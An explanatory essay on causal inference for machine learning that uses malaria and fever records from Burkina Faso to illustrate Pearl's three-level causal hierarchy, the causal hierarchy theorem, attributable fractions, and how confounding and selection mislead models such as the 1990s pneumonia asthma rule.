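# Fever, malaria and machine learning: why correlations mislead, and whether causes can be learned from data

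## Fever and malaria: what a correlation says and what it leaves out

Two things are correlated, or associated, when learning about one changes the probability of the other. One thing causes another when changing the first from outside would change the second. Causal inference, a field shared by statistics, epidemiology, economics and computer science, studies when data about associations can support conclusions about causes. This matters for machine learning, in which programs learn rules from examples, because most of these programs learn associations and people then want to act on the results.

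Malaria, a parasitic infection spread by mosquitoes, and fever, its most characteristic symptom, make a convenient test case. *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, uses them as an example. The interviewer's introduction summarizes Pearl's view that machines need to be able to reason that malaria causes fever, not just correlate the two. Pearl had done much to build machines that correlate. In the 1980s he devised Bayesian networks, a way of computing efficiently with many linked probabilities, which let a program conclude that a patient back from Africa with fever and body aches most likely had malaria. But "Associations are not enough", he told the magazine. An equation linking a barometer's reading to a coming storm works equally well in either direction, so it doesn't show that the storm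 moves the needle or that pushing the needle down won't bring on a storm.

### What a program learns from clinic records

The standard way to learn a prediction from examples is supervised learning. The program receives records of past patients, each with some features (temperature, age, month) and a label (parasites in the blood or none). It then adjusts the numbers inside a formula *f* until the average error on those records is as small as it can make it:

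minimise (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the set of features of patient *i*, yᵢ is the label, and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Under the usual penalties, the best possible *f* is a conditional probability, the share of infected people among patients with those features. The guarantee covers new patients only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. The procedure uses no information about what causes what, so it works the same way whether it predicts infection from fever or fever from infection.

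*Accuracy of a rapid diagnostic test on the diagnosis of malaria infection* (Bisoffi, Sirima and colleagues, 2010) reports records of this sort from ten primary care centres in south-west Burkina Faso. The study enrolled 5,236 patients older than six months with any complaint, except those who needed urgent care. Recruitment took place in 2006, from late April to mid-May, at the end of the dry season, and again in October, at the end of the rains. Fever meant an armpit temperature of at least 37.5 °C. Experienced microscopists, who did not know which patients had a fever, searched each blood sample for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes most malaria deaths.

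| Season | Infected, among patients with fever | Infected, among patients without fever | Feverish, among infected patients | Feverish, among uninfected patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 186 of 852 (22%) | 213 of 1,382 (15%) | 186 of 399 (47%) | 666 of 1,835 (36%) |
| Rainy | 841 of 1,317 (64%) | 623 of 1,669 (37%) | 841 of 1,464 (57%) | 476 of 1,522 (31%) |

M = 1 denotes a patient with malaria infection, and F = 1 denotes a patient with fever. An association is a statistical dependence between the two. Both seasons show one, because P(M = 1 | F = 1), the probability of infection given fever, exceeds P(M = 1 | F = 0). The last two columns group the same patients by infection instead of by fever, and they show the same dependence. A supervised learner given only temperatures as input would learn the percentages in the table and could do no better. If someone trained it in October and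 used it in May, its predictions would be wrong, because the share of fever patients who are infected falls from about two in three to about one in five.

### From infection to fever

Malaria causes fever through a biological process that the table does not show. The parasites multiply inside red blood cells and burst them, which releases hemozoin, a waste product of their feeding on hemoglobin. Immune cells respond by releasing signalling proteins, chiefly interleukin-1β and tumour necrosis factor. *Immune regulation of host energy metabolism and periodicity of malaria parasites* describes how these proteins act on the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that regulates body temperature. There they trigger the synthesis of prostaglandin E2, which raises the temperature that the body maintains. A variable's mechanism is a process like this one, in which its direct causes and chance influences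 together produce its value.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly causes. For the clinic, it could be as small as M → F ← B, where B = 1 means the patient has another illness, such as pneumonia, influenza or typhoid, strong enough to cause a fever without malaria. The graph shows the direction of each effect but doesn't quantify it. A structural causal model does, using a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and noise.

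Lee and Small (2016), in *Estimating the Malaria Attributable Fever Fraction*, give a function that suits fever well. Each child has a threshold density of parasites above which the immune response brings on a fever, and the threshold varies with inherited traits and with immunity from earlier infections. Let S = 1 if the patient's infection, when there is one, passes that threshold. Then

F = 1 if (M = 1 and S = 1) or B = 1, and otherwise F = 0.

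Lee and Small compare this to parallel circuits, since either route alone can light the lamp. The function accounts for the many people in the table who carry parasites but feel no fever. Immunity has raised their threshold, so M = 1 while S = 0. The function also allows for a patient who has parasites and an unrelated fever.

Fever also kills malaria parasites, so infection and fever affect each other. Lee and Small cite an estimate that a fever of 38.8 °C kills half of the parasites and one of 40 °C kills 92 per cent. A graph without loops can still represent this if it has separate variables for each day, so that Monday's infection causes Tuesday's fever, and Tuesday's fever reduces the number of parasites on Wednesday.

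### What happens to the infection if the fever comes down

An intervention, which Pearl writes do(F = 0), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) describe this operation in a structural causal model as replacing the variable's equation with a constant. Replacing the equation for F with F = 0 leaves the equation for M unchanged, so lowering the fever does not affect the infection.

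The rainy-season counts show how much this can differ from the association. Among patients without fever, 37 per cent had parasites, compared with 49 per cent of all patients. Someone who read "no fever" in the records as "fever removed" would expect a clinic that brought every temperature down to normal to find parasites in 37 per cent of its patients. On the simple graph, the figure would stay at 49 per cent.

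Giving paracetamol is an imperfect version of do(F = 0). Kofoed, Ursing and colleagues (2011) treated 338 children with malaria with the antimalarial drug chloroquine and randomly assigned them to also receive paracetamol or a placebo (*Paracetamol versus placebo in treatment of non-severe malaria in children in Guinea-Bissau*). On day three, 19 children in the paracetamol group and 21 in the placebo group still had parasites. This fits the graph, but it is a weak test because chloroquine was clearing the parasites in both groups, and the median temperatures differed noticeably only on the first evening (36.8 °C against 37.2 °C). Paracetamol also doesn't reliably hold F at zero. *Febrile temperature enhances Plasmodium falciparum cytoadhesion by disrupting the endothelial glycocalyx* reports that severely ill children in Zambia and Malawi all had fevers despite standard paracetamol treatment,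 and a tenth of them reached 40 °C or more.

When trials find that paracetamol affects malaria parasites, the effect is the opposite of what the correlation would suggest. Kofoed and colleagues cite a trial in Gabon in which children given the drug took longer to clear their parasites. Laboratory work suggests a reason. *Temperature Dependence of Plasmodium falciparum Erythrocytic Stage Development* found that continuous heat slowed the parasites' multiplication, while a short spike made no significant difference. However, *Febrile Temperature Elevates the Expression of Phosphatidylserine* notes that some clinical studies find slower clearance with fever-reducing drugs and others do not. If the effect is real, bringing the fever down leaves slightly more infection behind, even though patients without fever are less likely to have malaria.

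Giving an antimalarial drug is an attempt at the opposite intervention, do(M = 0). This intervention changes the fever because the equation for F contains M. Experiments that deliberately infect volunteers, do(M = 1), confirm that malaria causes fever.

### Whose fever was due to malaria

A doctor seeing a feverish child who has tested positive for malaria parasites also wants to know whether the child would have a fever now if she had never been infected. This is a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Nobody can observe the answer, because the child was infected.

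The model makes the question computable. The child has M = 1 and F = 1, so at least one of S and B must equal 1. If we set M to 0 and change nothing else about her, her fever depends only on B and disappears exactly when B = 0. The probability that the fever would disappear, averaged over all infected patients with fever, is called the *probability of necessity*.

At the rainy-season rates, about 575 of every 1,000 infected patients have a fever. If other illnesses are as common among the infected as among the uninfected, 313 of the 1,000 would have had a fever anyway. That leaves 262 patients, or 46 per cent of the 575, whose fever depends on malaria. If we also assume that S and B are independent, a further 119 patients have both a malaria infection and another illness that are each strong enough to cause a fever. Malaria alone would have been enough to cause their fever, but curing it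 would not have ended the fever. Including these patients raises the share to 381 of 575, or 66 per cent.

Epidemiologists call the quantity they are after the attributable fraction. Bisoffi and colleagues defined it as the proportion of fevers among infected patients that would not have occurred without the infection, which is the 46 per cent kind of number. They estimated it, however, with a formula that gives the 66 per cent kind:

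attributable fraction = (OR − 1) / OR

OR is the odds ratio, the odds of fever among the infected divided by the odds of fever among the uninfected. For the rainy-season table it is (841/623) ÷ (476/1,046), or 2.97, and the formula gives 66 per cent. Using the ratio of probabilities (57 per cent to 31 per cent) instead gives 46 per cent. The two versions give nearly the same answer when fever is rare, but fever was common in these clinics, and Lee and Small prove that the odds version then overstates the share of fevers that would vanish. One can defend the formula by treating the patients without fever as stand-ins for a wider population in which few people are feverish on a given day, but that adds an assumption about who comes to a clinic.

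The published fractions are 11 per cent in the dry season and 69 per cent in the rainy season. They differ from the raw table's 35 and 66 per cent because Bisoffi and colleagues removed patients with a recent history of fever from the comparison group, analysed different parasite densities separately, and adjusted for age. These steps change the rainy-season figure little. In the dry season, removing the recently feverish lowers the figure from 35 to 30 per cent, and the adjustment for age accounts for the rest of the drop. Feverish patients that season averaged 11.5 years old, and the comparison group 22.7. If the young both carry parasites more often and catch more of the other illnesses that cause fever, then age is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables associated even where neither affects the other. On these numbers, confounding by age produced most of the crude dry-season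 association.

The 11 per cent figure is uncertain. For patients with 401 to 4,000 parasites per microlitre, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.7, which would mean that infection protected against fever, and the study set that group's fraction to zero. Using the negative value instead would have reduced the dry-season total to roughly zero. Eleven patients with very heavy infections account for more than two-fifths of the 11 per cent, and the study gives no margin of error for the fraction. It seems safe to say that malaria caused few of the fevers in May, but not whether it caused one in ten or one in fifty of the infected patients' fevers.

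Even careful arithmetic doesn't remove the need for causal assumptions. Tian and Pearl show that the version with probabilities equals the probability of necessity if two conditions hold. The first is no confounding, so that uninfected patients show what would have happened to the infected ones without their parasites. The second is no prevention (technically, monotonicity), which means that infection never stops a fever that a person would otherwise have had. Without the second condition, the data give only a range, which for the rainy-season table is 46 to 100 per cent, assuming no confounding. The upper end sounds absurd but is possible, because the counts would be the same if malaria caused every fever that infected patients have and also prevented every fever that other illnesses would have given them.

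Lee and Small consider monotonicity biologically plausible because more parasites burst more cells and release more hemozoin. They trust the measured parasite counts less. Fever of any origin kills parasites, so a patient with influenza and a harmless background malaria infection may show fewer parasites than he carried the day before. In simulations where malaria caused 50 per cent of fevers, estimates from four existing methods ranged from 26 to 37 per cent when fever killed half the parasites and the counts contained error.

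The same formula is also relevant to lawsuits. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes litigation over silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required a doubling of risk as proof that an implant had caused a particular plaintiff's illness. If there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the illness, the probability of necessity reaches one half when the risk doubles. The crude rainy-season ratio is 1.84, just below the court's threshold, so it would not have been accepted as proof that malaria caused the average infected patient's fever.

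### Why estimates from other places differ

Dalrymple, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the contribution of Plasmodium falciparum malaria to febrile illness*, combined 38 household surveys from 24 African countries, with malaria test results and two-week fever histories for 155,369 children under five. They estimate that across Africa in 2014, 35.7 per cent of all fevers were accompanied by a malaria infection, and that 28.0 per cent of those fevers, or 10.0 per cent of all fevers, were attributable to it. The attributable share of fevers in infected children ranged from 14.7 per cent in Niger to 86.9 per cent in Swaziland. They count a fever as malarial only if no other illness would have caused it anyway, which matches the counterfactual definition. One weakness is that the data depend on what caregivers remembered. Another is that fevers caused jointly by two mild infections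 are counted as non-malarial, although curing the malaria would have prevented them.

A preprint from eastern Uganda, *Estimating malaria attributable fraction using quantitative PCR in a longitudinal cohort* (Martin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives a figure twice as high. The researchers followed 659 people for up to three years and measured parasites with a DNA test that detects far lighter infections than a microscope can. They attribute 58 per cent of fevers in infected people to malaria, with an interval from 44 to 73 per cent. The share was 72 per cent in children under five, 56 per cent between five and fifteen, and 45 per cent in adults. Bisoffi and colleagues had found a similar decline with age in the rainy season, from 88 per cent in infants to 40 per cent in people of fifteen and over. Growing immunity would produce such a decline.

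Different definitions probably explain part of the gap between 28 and 58 per cent. Martin and colleagues treat parasite densities in feverish people as a mixture of two distributions, one like that of infected people without symptoms and one typical of malarial fever, and estimate the size of the malarial part. Lee and Small had shown that such methods recover the share of fevers that malaria would have been sufficient to cause, including those that another illness would have caused anyway. The populations also differ. The Ugandan participants had free daily access to care and a high rate of infection, and the study overlapped with the spread of Covid-19.

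Even with one definition and perfect measurement, the fraction would vary, because it depends on every other source of fever in the area. In the model above, if the share of people with another fever-causing illness rises from 31 to 60 per cent while malaria's effect on the body stays the same, the proportion of infected patients' fevers that would not have occurred without malaria falls from 46 to 20 per cent.

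Bisoffi and colleagues estimate that in the dry season, when a feverish patient tested positive on a rapid malaria test, there was only a 9 per cent chance that malaria was causing the fever. The patient should still get malaria treatment, but clinicians who see a positive result may stop looking for whatever is actually making the patient ill.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges these kinds of questions in a hierarchy with three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining).

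| Level | Question about fever and malaria | In symbols | Rainy-season answer from the raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | How likely is infection, given a fever? | P(M = 1 ∣ F = 1) | 64%, straight from the records |
| 2. Intervention | How common is infection if the clinic removes every fever? | P(M = 1 ∣ do(F = 0)) | 49%, if fever does not act on infection |
| 3. Counterfactual | How many infected patients' fevers would not have occurred without the infection? | P(F would be 0 had M been 0 ∣ M = 1, F = 1) | 46%, if there is no confounding and no prevention |

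A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds in the hierarchy, but the reverse does not hold. It has been proved mathematically that records of what happened, however many there are, do not by themselves settle what an intervention would do. Experiments alone do not settle counterfactual questions either. A perfect trial of an antimalarial drug would show how much fever the drug prevents on average, but not how a particular treated child's week would have gone without it.

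Pearl applies this to machine learning. Researchers had objected to him that deep learning (the training of large layered networks) is more than curve-fitting, because it is designed to avoid fitting chance patterns in its data too closely. He replied that the choice of objective makes no difference. A system that optimises some property of the observed data, "however noble or sophisticated", stays on the first level as long as it refers to nothing outside those data. That seems right for the program trained on clinic records, which could reproduce every percentage in the Burkina Faso table and still provide no grounds for preferring an antimalarial to paracetamol.

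## Why observation alone does not settle what an intervention will do

When Pearl told Quanta Magazine that associations are not enough, he added that this was "a mathematical fact, not opinion". That is true of one part of his argument. Written out, the argument is:

1. A program that only optimises some property of its observed data can learn at most how often each combination of values occurs.
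2. Those frequencies do not determine what an intervention would do.
3. Deep learning systems are programs of this kind.
4. Therefore deep learning systems cannot answer questions about interventions.

Observed frequencies alone do not determine what an intervention will do. This is a mathematical fact, and the clinic counts from Burkina Faso are enough to demonstrate it. Whether deep learning systems learn only from such frequencies depends on how people train them, so no theorem can settle that question.

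### Three models of the same table

Bisoffi and colleagues have complete rainy-season records for 2,986 patients. Suppose someone who knows nothing about malaria wants to write a program that generates patients like these. In model A, infection causes fever (M → F), so the program first infects a patient with probability 0.49, then gives the patient a fever with probability 0.57 if infected and 0.31 if not. In model B, fever causes infection (F → M), so the program first gives the patient a fever with probability 0.44, then an infection with probability 0.64 if feverish and 0.37 if not.

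| Patients | Count | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, fever | 841 | 28% | 0.49 × 0.57 | 0.44 × 0.64 |
| Infected, no fever | 623 | 21% | 0.49 × 0.43 | 0.56 × 0.37 |
| Not infected, fever | 476 | 16% | 0.51 × 0.31 | 0.44 × 0.36 |
| Not infected, no fever | 1,046 | 35% | 0.51 × 0.69 | 0.56 × 0.63 |

Both models reproduce every row because P(M) × P(F | M) and P(F) × P(M | F) are two ways of writing the same probability. Any table of two variables can be split in either order, so without further assumptions the table gives no reason to prefer one arrow to the other.

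Suppose the clinic suppresses every fever, do(F = 0). In model A, the program determines infection before fever, so 49 per cent of patients are still infected. In model B, every patient reaches the infection step without a fever, and the share infected drops to 37 per cent. Although the models match for every patient on record, their predictions under this intervention differ by 117 infections per 1,000 patients.

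In model C, a hidden cause H produces both the infection and the fever, and neither affects the other. H has four states, one for each row of the table, with probabilities 0.28, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.35. H could be living conditions that expose some people to mosquitoes, some to influenza and some to both. Model C also fits the counts perfectly, but if it is correct, treating the infection would have no effect on the fever.

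| Model | Infected after do(F = 0) | Feverish after do(M = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A: infection causes fever | 49% | 31% |
| B: fever causes infection | 37% | 44% |
| C: a hidden cause produces both | 49% | 44% |

Doctors reject models B and C because of evidence that is not in the table, such as experiments that deliberately infected volunteers. Knowing only that infection comes before fever would rule out B but leave A and C, which make different predictions about whether curing malaria reduces fever.

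More patients would not help either. With 2,986 records, the sampling error on the 49 per cent figure is about two percentage points in each direction. A billion records would reduce that error to almost nothing, but the 12-point gap between A and B would remain.

The counts do limit the answer. Suppressing fever changes nothing for the 1,669 patients who had none, so the 623 infected people among them stay infected. The records don't show what would happen to the other 1,317 patients, so anywhere from none to all of them could be infected once their fever is gone. That puts the result of do(F = 0) between 623 and 1,940 infections, or 21 to 65 per cent, a range too wide to be of much use to a clinic. Ibeling and Icard (2021) note in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that the inequalities behind such a range hold in every structural causal model.

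Recording more variables doesn't necessarily show what an intervention will do. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three variables. In one model, X is a coin flip, Z is a copy of X with occasional errors, and Y is a copy of Z with occasional errors. The other model runs the chain backwards, from Y to Z to X. Both produce the same frequencies for all eight combinations of values. If each copying step goes wrong one time in ten, then when X is set to 1, Y equals 1 in 82 per cent of cases in the forward model and in 50 per cent in the backward one, where X has no influence on Y.

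Both chains are also valid Bayesian networks for the same data, and so are models A and B. Pearl once believed that probabilities could express all human knowledge, including causality. Bareinboim and colleagues quote him as saying that his research changed direction completely when he realized they couldn't.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

The problem with malaria and fever is not peculiar to that example. Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that for almost any system, complete knowledge of one of Pearl's three levels leaves some questions at the levels above it unanswered.

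The precise version covers all structural causal models without loops over a fixed, finite list of measured variables, each with finitely many values. Hidden causes are allowed. Two models agree at a level if every question at that level has the same answer in both. Let T be the true model. A higher level *collapses* to a lower one, relative to T, if every model that agrees with T at the lower level also agrees with it at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, anyone with enough observations could work out the effect of every intervention from any model that fits them. The theorem is that the models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero.

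Measure here means length, area or volume, extended to more dimensions. Bareinboim and colleagues treat models that imply all the same counterfactuals as one, and represent each such group as a point in a many-dimensional cube. "Almost always" then means that a point drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the cube has zero chance of landing on a collapse. In the same sense, a random point in a square has zero chance of falling on a particular line, even though the square contains points on that line.

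One exception is a system in which X is a coin flip and Y always equals X because X determines it. Experiments on this system settle every counterfactual. People build deterministic devices like this on purpose, so we can't infer from the theorem how often such a collapse occurs in the systems people deal with.

For the step from observation to intervention, however, some rival model always fits the same observations and predicts different effects. If the variables in the true model influence each other, the rival in the proof is like model C, with one hidden cause behind everything. If they don't, the rival includes an added influence that the data cannot reveal. Suppose half of all patients recover, whether or not they took a drug. The drug may be useless. But perhaps a quarter of all patients would recover only with the drug, and none of them happen to take it. Giving it to everyone would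 then raise recovery from 50 to 75 per cent.

Even a perfect trial may not settle counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who died after taking a drug would have lived without it. Suppose half the patients given the drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. In one model that fits this result, the drug does nothing. In another, half the patients recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. For a patient who took the drug and died, the drug made no difference in the first model but was fatal in the second.

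*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the obstacle in terms of trials. Randomisation reveals how outcomes would be distributed if everyone took the treatment and if no one did, but not which outcomes belong to the same person. The assumption that malaria never prevents a fever supplies part of this missing information.

Ibeling and Icard later proved a topological version, which concerns the hypotheses that data could ever verify. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests, on ever more data, accepts it with a probability approaching one when it is true and keeps the risk of accepting it when it is false below a fixed bound. A set of distributions is verifiable exactly when it is *open*, meaning that whenever a distribution belongs to the set, so do all distributions sufficiently close to it. Finite data can never separate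 a distribution from others arbitrarily close to it, so a hypothesis cannot be verified if it is true of one distribution but false of others arbitrarily close to it.

The experimental results that would settle all counterfactuals form a *meagre* set, one so sparse that it contains no open set except the empty one. Even a researcher who could run every conceivable experiment as often as she liked could not verify that she was in one of these exceptional cases. Any assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions must therefore rest on something other than statistics. This result concerns inferring counterfactuals from experiments. For inferring the effects of interventions from observations, Ibeling and Icard have the simpler result that there are no exceptions, so observational data never settle the effects of all interventions.

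### Assumptions, actions and other people's experiments

Bareinboim and colleagues caution in a footnote that the theorem is not a general impossibility result. The theorem's practical corollary is that answering questions at one level takes *knowledge* at that level or higher, which need not be *data* from that level. For the clinic, the assumption that model A's graph is correct and that nothing hidden affects both variables is knowledge about interventions, and together with the observed counts it gives the answer of 49 per cent. *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers, overstates the corollary by citing it for the claim that a question at a given level requires data from that level.

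Bareinboim and colleagues also describe an invented population whose records are much more misleading, but can still be used with the help of an assumption. Of the patients who take a certain drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if everyone took it, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if no one did. The drug saves patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and kills all the others. Doctors prescribe it mainly to people with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people have high blood pressure.

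A program that fits survival to drug use would recommend the drug to everybody. Now add one piece of causal knowledge, that apart from chance the doctors go by blood pressure alone. Among patients with the same blood pressure, it is then a matter of luck who gets the drug, and the effect follows from a weighted average:

P(survival | do(drug)) = Σ P(survival | drug, z) × P(z)

Here z is blood pressure, either high or normal. About 24 per cent of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who take the drug survive. Among patients with normal blood pressure who take it, 1.6 per cent survive. The weighted average is 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.016, or 25 per cent. This is correct, and every number in the calculation comes from passive records.

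But we cannot confirm the assumption about the doctors from the records. Pearl observes that when a graph links all three variables in this way, the data cannot support or refute it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sums up the general point as "no causes in, no causes out". The view extends beyond Pearl's school. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) compare three frameworks in their review *Causal Inference*, and also hold that causal conclusions require assumptions beyond those of associational analysis.

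The theorem also allows for a program that collects data about interventions by setting X itself and observing Y. What the program learns doesn't automatically extend to actions that nobody has tried. After giving paracetamol to a thousand patients, it would have learned a good deal about paracetamol but nothing about vaccines, unless it had a model connecting the two.

A learner can also get such data without acting, by reading the results of somebody else's experiment. If researchers assigned a drug by coin flip, then P(recovery | drug) equals P(recovery | do(drug)), so a program that only fits the first also estimates the second. But someone has to know that a coin decided who got the drug, because the numbers in a trial's results look like any other numbers. The records of the invented population also describe what people did, but there the doctors chose whom to treat, and the association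 had the wrong sign.

### Is deep learning "just curve fitting"?

Quanta's introduction to the 2018 interview quotes Pearl as saying that all the impressive achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting". But in the interview he also said he was very impressed, because no one had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. His complaint was about which questions it could answer, and some parts of that argument hold up better than others.

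A program that has learned only frequencies, like the one trained on clinic records, can still give right answers about interventions. If model A is true, 57 per cent is both the share of infected patients who have a fever and the share who would have one if somebody infected everyone, so the program would get the effect of infection right by reporting the association. But it would also report 37 per cent for the effect of suppressing fever, which is wrong. "Cannot answer" should therefore be "has nothing in its data to tell a right answer from a wrong one". A program might also have a built-in preference for the correct graph, but its right answers would then be due to whoever built in the preference, or to luck.

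The weakest part is the claim that deep learning systems are all of this kind. Pearl told Quanta that all the machine-learning work of the day was "conducted in diagnostic mode", like labelling a picture "cat" or "tiger". That was an exaggeration even then. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow, and researchers had already combined it with deep networks to play board games. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the second level, and Pearl acknowledges in his own paper that planning programs learn the effects of interventions by carrying out actions. A deep network is a flexible formula plus a way of fitting it, so the level of its answers depends on where the data came from and what else the builders assumed.

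The January 2018 version of Pearl's paper listed seven tasks beyond the reach of "current machine learning systems". In the later author's version, Pearl (2018) describes them as beyond "associational learning systems". The later claim is much easier to defend and close to true by definition, but it leaves open which real systems are purely associational.

Curve fitting also helps answer causal questions. In the drug example, someone still has to estimate survival for each combination of drug and blood pressure. Counting is enough for two yes-or-no variables, but hundreds of measurements per patient require a flexible fitted function, and Pearl writes that deep learning excels at fitting these. He objects that researchers were fitting functions without first using a causal model to derive which function they needed.

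Pearl concludes that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines". The words "solely" and "model-blind" limit this claim, and the same paper accepts that, under mild assumptions, programs can infer a set of possible causal graphs from data. In the interview, he expected that people would program models of the world into machines within perhaps ten years, and that machines would later propose and test such models themselves. Given the theorem, the causal assumptions or experimental evidence must come from somewhere. It is an empirical question whether people must write them in explicitly or a large network can learn them from the right training data.

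## How misleading correlations get into training data

In the rainy season, most of the association between malaria and fever in the Burkina Faso records probably exists because the parasites cause fever. Other associations would mislead anyone who acted on them, usually because of confounders, effects mistaken for causes, selection on a collider, or past decisions that affected the data.

### Four sources

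A confounder is a common cause of two variables. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) borrows an example from Pearl in which the season affects both a lawn sprinkler and the rain. Suppose the dry season lasts half the year, and during it the sprinkler runs on 80 per cent of days and rain falls on 10 per cent. In the wet season, the sprinkler runs on 20 per cent of days and rain falls on 60 per cent. Within each season, the sprinkler and the rain are independent. Over the whole year, it rains on 20 per cent of days with the sprinkler on and 50 per cent of days with it off. But running the sprinkler every day would not change how often it rains, which is 35 per cent of days over the year.

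Confounding can reverse a trend, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the outcome rises with a feature in every setting, but a hidden common cause differs between settings, so a straight line fitted to all the data slopes downwards. In collections of X-rays, the hospital can be the common cause, because each hospital leaves its own marks on the images and has a different proportion of ill patients.

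An effect can also be mistaken for a cause. Malaria parasites burst red blood cells, so many patients become anaemic. Suppose 50 of 100 infected patients are anaemic, compared with 20 of 100 uninfected patients. Then 71 per cent of the anaemic patients have malaria, against 38 per cent of the rest, which makes anaemia a useful warning sign. But someone who took it for a cause would wrongly expect blood transfusions, which treat anaemia, to prevent malaria.

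A collider is a variable that two others both cause. Even if those two are unrelated in the population, they can be associated among people selected by the collider's value. For example, a village of 1,000 people might have 200 with malaria, 100 with an injury and 20 with both, as we'd expect if the two are unrelated. Everyone with either problem goes to the clinic, and nobody else does (malaria → clinic visit ← injury). Of the 100 injured patients, 20 have malaria. The other 180 patients all have it, because otherwise they wouldn't have come, so in the clinic's records an injury seems to protect against malaria.

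Looking at one season at a time removes the false link between sprinkler and rain, but restricting the data can also create a false link, as looking only at clinic patients does between injury and malaria. Adjusting for every recorded variable is therefore not a safe way to remove misleading associations. To choose which ones to adjust for, someone has to know which variables are common causes and which are common effects.

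Finally, medical records contain doctors' decisions, which sometimes show up as features. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on pneumonia records. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients who had no result for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can reveal kidney damage. Presumably doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy (patient's condition → doctor's decision → missing result). Cancelling the test would not make patients safer. A decision can also change the outcome. If doctors treat one group so well that few of its members die, the records will link belonging to that group with survival (group → treatment → survival).

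### Who came to the clinics

The Burkina Faso patients are a selected group because all had come to a clinic and none needed urgent care. About 9 per cent of the patients Bisoffi and colleagues asked to take part did not consent.

People without fever also come to a clinic, with wounds, coughs or aches from a malaria infection that hasn't caused a fever, so they are not a fair sample of villagers without fever. In the rainy season, 731 of the 1,669 patients without fever reported having had one in the previous three days. Of these, 42 per cent were infected, compared with 34 per cent of the other 938. Many of the 731 had probably come because of a fever that had gone down by the time a research assistant took their temperature. Including them makes infection look more common among people without fever, so the table understates the link between malaria and fever. People with a slight fever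 from a cold may stay at home, which would have the opposite effect by removing uninfected people with fever from the table. The clinic records alone can't show which effect is larger.

A household survey avoids this problem by going to people's homes. *Paracheck® rapid diagnostic test for detecting malaria infection in under five children* (Samadoulougou, Kirakoya-Samadoulougou and colleagues, 2014) used a nationally representative sample of 14,947 households in Burkina Faso. All children under five in every second household were eligible.

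### What more data can fix

Some correlations are accidents of a small sample. Two unrelated variables measured on *n* people will typically show a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred people and 0.01 for ten thousand. With many features, a few will stand out by luck. Of 46 irrelevant features tested at the 5 per cent significance level, about two will pass. Caruana and colleagues suspect such an accident in their pneumonia model, where the risk of death falls after the age of 100. Very few of the patients were over 95, so records of more centenarians would probably flatten the curve.

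More records from the same source don't remove confounding or selection. After a million days of weather records, rain would still be less common on days with the sprinkler on. If a thousand more villages like the one above sent in their clinic records, injuries would still seem to prevent malaria. The remedy is a different kind of data, such as a measurement of the confounder, a survey of people who stayed at home, or an experiment. Some methods for inferring causal graphs also allow for unmeasured confounders.

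A non-causal correlation can also come from a real process rather than an accident or a mistake. Fever doesn't cause malaria, but a stable biological process links them, so a raised temperature can help a nurse decide whom to test first.

### The asthma rule

The best-known misleading association in medical machine learning comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia project. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which would be cheaper and more comfortable than a hospital stay.

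*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals. About 11 per cent of the patients died. Each record listed 46 findings, including age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and chest X-ray results. The researchers built the models from 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

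The methods ranged from logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each finding, to a neural network with about 600 adjustable numbers. For every model, fewer than 1.5 per cent of patients died among the roughly 30 per cent with the lowest predicted risk. Cooper and colleagues estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and any of the other methods would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients. Training the neural network on more than about 3,000 patients brought little improvement.

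One method learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk when systolic blood pressure is below 60. Another rule predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with a history of asthma. Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule, but Caruana, who had worked on the project, described it with his colleagues in 2015. They also found the same pattern when they trained a new model on the 14,199 records.

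Doctors consider asthma a serious risk for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, the care there was so effective that these patients died less often than others, which led to the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. A program that used this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home.

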